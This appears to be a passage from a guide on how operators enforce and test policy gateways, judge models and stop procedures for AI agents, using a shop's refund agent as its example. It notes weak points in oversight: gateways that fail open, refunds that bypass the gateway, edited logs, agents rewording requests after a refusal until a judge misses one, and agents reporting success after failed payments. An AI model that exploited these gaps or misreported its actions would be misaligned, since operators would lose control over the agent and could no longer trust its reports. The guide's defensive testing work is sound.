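Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. For the refund limit per order, the state is the amount already refunded. A monitor can therefore enforce rules that depend on past actions, and Basin et al. (2012) also count history-based access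 rules as enforceable.

Ray extends the result to agent gateways, which can refuse a call and let the agent continue. A gateway can enforce a safety property exactly when it can store the relevant history and obtain the necessary facts. It could therefore enforce one rule against the Cowork upload and another against the split refund, but someone has to think of each rule and write it.

The theorem doesn't rule out a gateway that blocks lies either. "Never send a customer a false statement" is a safety property, because the harm happens at a definite step. But a gateway can't reliably tell whether a statement is false.

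The theorem does exclude a guarantee that something will eventually happen. Suppose the shop requires that every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it. However long the agent has ignored a complaint, it could still pay tomorrow, so the policy has never definitely failed. Halting the agent wouldn't pay the customer anyway. A 14-day deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce it, because the monitor can't stop time. The shop would need a separate process, such as a daily list of unanswered complaints for an employee to handle.

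### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. The paper's edit automaton can suppress an action, let the program continue as though the action had happened, and carry it out later. Databases do something similar when they hold a group of changes until the transaction is complete.

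An edit automaton can hold an action and release it later, so it can enforce some policies that a run breaks for a while and then satisfies again. In Ray's example, every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The automaton holds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both. A gateway that has to decide immediately can't enforce this policy exactly. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block a run that would have complied.

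The method works only for actions whose results the agent doesn't need immediately. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't just pretend to send an email when the program needs the reply. The shop could hold changes to its own records until the agent finishes a task, and even hold a refund for a few minutes. But if the next step depends on the customer receiving the money, the refund has to go out first. Tether also holds effects back, but only to determine what a command does before its changes take effect. The policies it enforces are still safety properties.

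### Harm that shows only across runs

Suppose the shop allows refunds to depend on the complaint and the order, but not on the customer's surname. The agent refunds one customer for a broken cup and refuses another with the same complaint and a foreign-sounding name. Neither decision breaks a rule on its own, so the problem appears only when someone compares them.

This is a question of information flow, that is, whether one piece of information influences another. Schneider explains that the answer depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. A policy about information flow therefore doesn't meet his condition that each run can be judged on its own.

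Pandey and colleagues studied a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In their example, the user has the same free slots in two runs. The assistant offers slot 10 when the busy time is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Both offers are permissible, but the choice between them reveals something about the interview.

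A monitor that examines only single runs and never raises a false alarm provably can't detect any violation of a policy that compares pairs of runs. A run compared with itself never shows a difference, so every single run complies, and the monitor has to let them all through, however intelligent it is.

Nine language models judged the assistant's individual actions in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked the leak. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in 3 trials but also blocked a harmless version in 1. When the same models received both runs together, eight recognized the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

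The theorem doesn't show that agents often leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no such leak in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. An operator can enforce a stricter policy that applies to single runs, such as blocking every message after the assistant has read why the user is busy. This prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

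Otherwise, someone has to compare runs. The shop could give its agent the same complaint under different surnames and check whether the decisions differ. Or it could remove the customer's name, and the email address that often contains it, before the agent decides on the refund, so that the decision can't depend on the name.

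## How can an operator test the controls?

A gateway that enforces nothing looks the same as a working one until it receives a call it should refuse. Operators can check for such faults before launch, on launch day and while the agent is in service.

### Analysing the policy

Automated reasoning tools can find mistakes in a Cedar policy before it takes effect. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples. One rule permits a refund if the customer's tier equals "Gold" and also equals "Platinum". It never permits anything, because "and" was written where "or" was meant. Another rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. In another policy, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers.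 Forbid rules override permit rules, so gold customers get no refunds.

AWS also offers an open-source tool that finds shadowed permits, which are rules that have no effect because another rule already allows everything they allow. Suppose an employee adds a rule that lets the refund agent pay up to $2,000 but forgets to remove the old $500 rule. The tool would flag the old rule, which someone could otherwise mistake for a working limit.

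An operator can also use analysis to compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. The comparison marks the discount tool as "more permissive" and the refund tool as "equivalent". It would also reveal a typing error that changed 500 to 5,000, as long as someone read the result.

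AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a strict mode that rejects any new rule it flags as overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. The alternative mode checks only that the rule fits the tools' published names and arguments. An operator who uses strict mode should check in advance whether it accepts the emergency rule that forbids every call, because that rule is restrictive on purpose.

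Analysis can't tell whether $500 is the right limit, or how often real customers' requests will run into it.

### Running in log-only mode

In log-only mode, which Google calls dry run, the gateway evaluates real calls and records its decisions without acting on them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to do this for a single rule. The shop could test its ban on gift-card refunds this way while the gateway keeps enforcing the $500 limit.

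AWS counts how often the trial rule matches a call and how often it would have changed the decision. A $900 gift-card refund adds to the first count but not the second, because the $500 limit already blocks it. If the second count stays at zero, AWS takes that as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic.

The count can also be zero because nothing evaluated the calls. Google Cloud lists three likely causes when its judge model returns no verdict: the engine isn't active, the gateway has no connection to it, or the calls use an address that the configuration doesn't cover. The shop can rule this out by sending a few small gift-card refunds of its own and checking that they appear in the count.

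AWS tests each trial rule against the enforced rules but not against other trial rules. Suppose the shop also tries out a rule that lets supervisors refund up to $2,000. The log shows that this rule would have allowed a supervisor's $1,000 gift-card refund, but the gift-card ban would block the refund if both trial rules were enforced. An operator who plans to enforce several rules together therefore needs to test the combination, for example by replaying recorded calls. When an operator is testing several kinds of control, Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends combining their logs into one "would have been blocked" report before enforcing any of them.

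Log-only mode doesn't show how the agent would react to a refusal. Ray points out that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, read-only rules prevented an agent from registering a medical patient, and most of its later calls failed because the patient wasn't registered. In log-only mode, the registration would have gone ahead, so the later calls would not have failed for that reason. The shop could find such effects by enforcing a new rule for a small share of customers first.

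### Labelling the would-be refusals

A control can catch attacks and still be unusable. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks in recorded runs but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. In a live test by Ray, a small judge model reduced successful attacks, but only because it blocked 78% of all the calls the agent proposed.

Before enforcing a rule, the operator should read a sample of the calls it would have refused and label each refusal right or wrong, which gives an estimate of the rule's precision. If 100 randomly chosen refusals are all right, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the rule's refusals are wrong. Each rule needs its own sample, because a set of rules can do well overall while one of them is nearly always wrong, as Reddy and colleagues found with their airline gates. They warn that gates tuned on one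 model may block too much on another, so the operator should repeat the labelling after a model update.

The reviewer should read a judge model's reasons as well as its verdicts. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud, the judge allows a refund because it matches the user's request and satisfies a rule about the length of the order number. The reason does not cover the refund amount, so a shop that expected the judge to enforce a spending limit would learn that it had not given the judge one.

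Precision doesn't measure how many harmful calls a rule lets through, and reading a random sample of allowed calls rarely finds them. If 100 calls in a million are harmful, a sample of 1,000 contains 0.1 harmful calls on average. Testers have to write harmful calls themselves, ideally paired with similar harmless ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* uses pairs of scenarios in which a record changes before the agent acts. Only one change in each pair makes the action wrong. At the shop, a colleague might either refund the order or correct the spelling of the customer's name just before the agent issues a refund. The rule should block the agent's refund in the first case and allow it in the second.

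### Sending a call that the gateway must refuse

On launch day, the shop can have its agent's harness request a $501 refund on a test order paid with the shop's own card. The shop then checks that the harness received a refusal, that the gateway logged it, and that the payment company issued no refund.

In guardscope, Toyoda and colleagues start measuring only after such a call has produced both a refusal and a log entry. They then count a denial as confirmed only if a separate sensor shows no trace of the action.

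If the harness received a refusal but the gateway logged none, the payment company may have rejected the test order, or the logging may be broken. If the gateway logged a refusal and the money still went out, the gateway may be in log-only mode. It is easy to leave it in that mode by mistake on AWS, where the engine and each rule have separate log-only settings. When the engine is in log-only mode, even rules marked "active" block nothing, though their denials still appear in the log.

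The shop should also test a $500 refund, which must go through. A gateway that refuses everything would pass the $501 test, and so would one that mistakenly allows only refunds under $500 instead of up to and including $500.

It makes sense to repeat both calls after every policy change, allowing a few seconds for the change to take effect. The calls test only one rule on one route, so if the agent can run code, the shop should also try the $501 refund from a script.

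### Comparing the log with an independent record

The shop can find refunds that bypassed the gateway by comparing the gateway's log with the payment company's records:

| Gateway's log | Payment record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Paid | Normal refund |
| Allowed | Not paid | The payment failed or is still pending |
| Refused | Paid | The refusal did not hold, or the money went out another way |
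| No entry | Paid | The refund bypassed the gateway, or an employee made it |

Matching is easier if each refund carries the same reference number in both records. In guardscope, each tool call carries an identifier that the control copies into its own log, so an operator can detect invented entries. Toyoda and colleagues investigate every unmatched event of a kind the control should have checked.

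A sensor in the operating system's kernel can provide the independent record for files and network connections, but matching takes more work because kernel records don't identify the tool call.

The two records can agree even when there is a fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a test that deliberately overrides a guardrail's verdict, so the log shows "pass" for a request that breaks the policy. At the shop, a refund that broke the policy would appear as allowed and paid. The shop could catch this by running the logged calls through a second copy of the fixed rules, which should always give the same answer for the same call.

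Somebody might also edit the log. AEGIS, the gateway by Yuan and colleagues, signs each record and links it to the one before with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If *dₙ* is the content of record *n*, its fingerprint is

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*dₙ* followed by *hₙ₋₁*)

Altering record 50 changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy stored in record 51. But deleting the newest records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and anyone with the signing key can rebuild the whole chain. The shop can guard against both by regularly copying the latest fingerprint to a system that the gateway's administrators can't change.

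### Switching the policy engine off

A gateway set to fail closed may still fail open. To check, the shop can switch off the policy engine at a quiet hour and request a $5 refund on a test order. If the refund goes through, the gateway fails open. The policy permits this refund anyway, so the test does no harm whatever the result.

A slow policy engine can reveal different faults from one that is down. The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Set up Agent Gateway* disables fail-open and sets a one-second timeout for the authorization service. *When Agentic Executions Fail* delays tool responses by about 15 seconds, and a similar delay in the policy engine would test that timeout.

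The shop should also make a single rule crash while the engine keeps running. The airline gates by Reddy and colleagues fail open in that case, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. Rules and judges may handle failures differently, so the shop should test each separately.

Testers need to give each configuration the same calls to compare them fairly. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) fixes the model's proposed calls before introducing any faults, then measures what changed in the target database. The agent's account would be less reliable because an agent can report success after a failed payment.

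### Rehearsing a stop

In a stop drill, the shop starts a run that pays small refunds to its own card, and an employee then stops it. The shop records when the employee pressed the button, when the screen showed that the agent had stopped, and when the last payment went out. If any payment went out after the screen showed the agent as stopped, the stop failed.

*Stop Means Stop* gives a precise way to time the last side effect. Its tests log each action at the commit point, after which the tool can't take it back. They also define in advance what counts as a failure, so nobody can later excuse a payment made after the stop. The shop should keep watching for at least as long as its slowest tool can run, and should also watch any subagents and scheduled jobs.

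If a faulty agent pays out $400 every ten seconds and the last payment goes out three minutes after an employee raises the alarm, the delay costs the shop another $7,200. Much of that delay may come from finding someone with the right login, so an unannounced drill is more realistic than an announced one. Even an unannounced drill doesn't test whether anyone would notice the problem.

After any drill, the shop should repeat the $501 test to make sure the controls are back on.

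### How much gets past several layers?

A hypothetical example shows how the error rates of fixed rules and a judge combine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are harmful. Fixed rules stop 60 of the harmful calls and block no harmless ones. A judge then checks the remaining calls. It misses 17% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, which are the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode.

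- Harmful calls that get through: 100 × 0.40 × 0.17 = 6.8, or about 7
- Harmless calls blocked: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000

The judge stops about 33 harmful calls and 4,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. If an operator sent every refusal to a human reviewer, the reviewer would read about 120 harmless calls for each harmful one.

The figure of 7 assumes that the judge does as well on the harmful calls that the rules miss as on the others. If the judge would miss 17 of the original 100, anywhere from none to all of those 17 could be among the 40 that get past the rules, so between 0 and 17 harmful calls could get through. If Anthropic's 17% comes from cases unlike the shop's, the judge could miss all 40. The shop should therefore measure the judge's miss rate on harmful test calls that its own rules let through.

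A better-trained model changes the number of harmful attempts. If it makes 10 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the results are:

| | Original model | Original model, judge's misses overlap fully with the rules' | Better-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Past the fixed rules | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| Past the judge | 7 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Harmless calls blocked | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

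Training the agent doesn't change the judge, so the judge still misses 17% of the same kinds of harmful call. Its measured miss rate could rise if training mostly removes the obvious attempts and leaves the subtle ones. The judge also still blocks 4,000 harmless calls, but it now stops only about 3 harmful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 3 would do.

Multiplying the rates also ignores what the agent does after a refusal, which is Ray's objection to such calculations. If an agent tries a harmful action three times and the judge has an independent 17% chance of missing it each time, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure is probably lower because a judge will often repeat its verdict on a similar call, but an agent that rewords its request after each refusal could come close to 43%.
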